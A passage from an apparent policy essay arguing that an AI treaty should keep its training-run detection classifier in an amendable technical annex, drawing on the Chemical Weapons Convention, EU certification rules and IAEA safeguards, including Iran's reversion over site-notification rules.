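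Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of controlled chemicals after the nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed in November 2019 to add the family of agents used there, and the addition took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The EU amended its cybersecurity certification scheme faster. Comments on the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025) opened on 4 August 2025, and the final version came into force on 29 December. Even five months would be enough time for a state to carry out several forbidden training runs.

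Nuclear safeguards offer a better model. A state's agreement with the IAEA sets out the main obligations, and a separate document, the subsidiary arrangements, covers the technical details, which the agency and the state can change together without renegotiating the agreement. An AI treaty could fix the size of run to detect, the detection goal and the highest permitted false-alarm rate in its main text, and leave the classifier, its threshold and the list of known disguises to a document that the joint committee can amend.

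A rule that is easy to update can also be easy for a state to abandon. In 2003 Iran agreed to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency about any new nuclear site as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the 1976 version of the rule, under which it could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The agency replied that a state could not change the arrangement alone. In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that was already under construction. An AI treaty should state that the latest agreed version of the classifier stays in force until both parties replace it, and that a state which reverts to an older version has broken the treaty.
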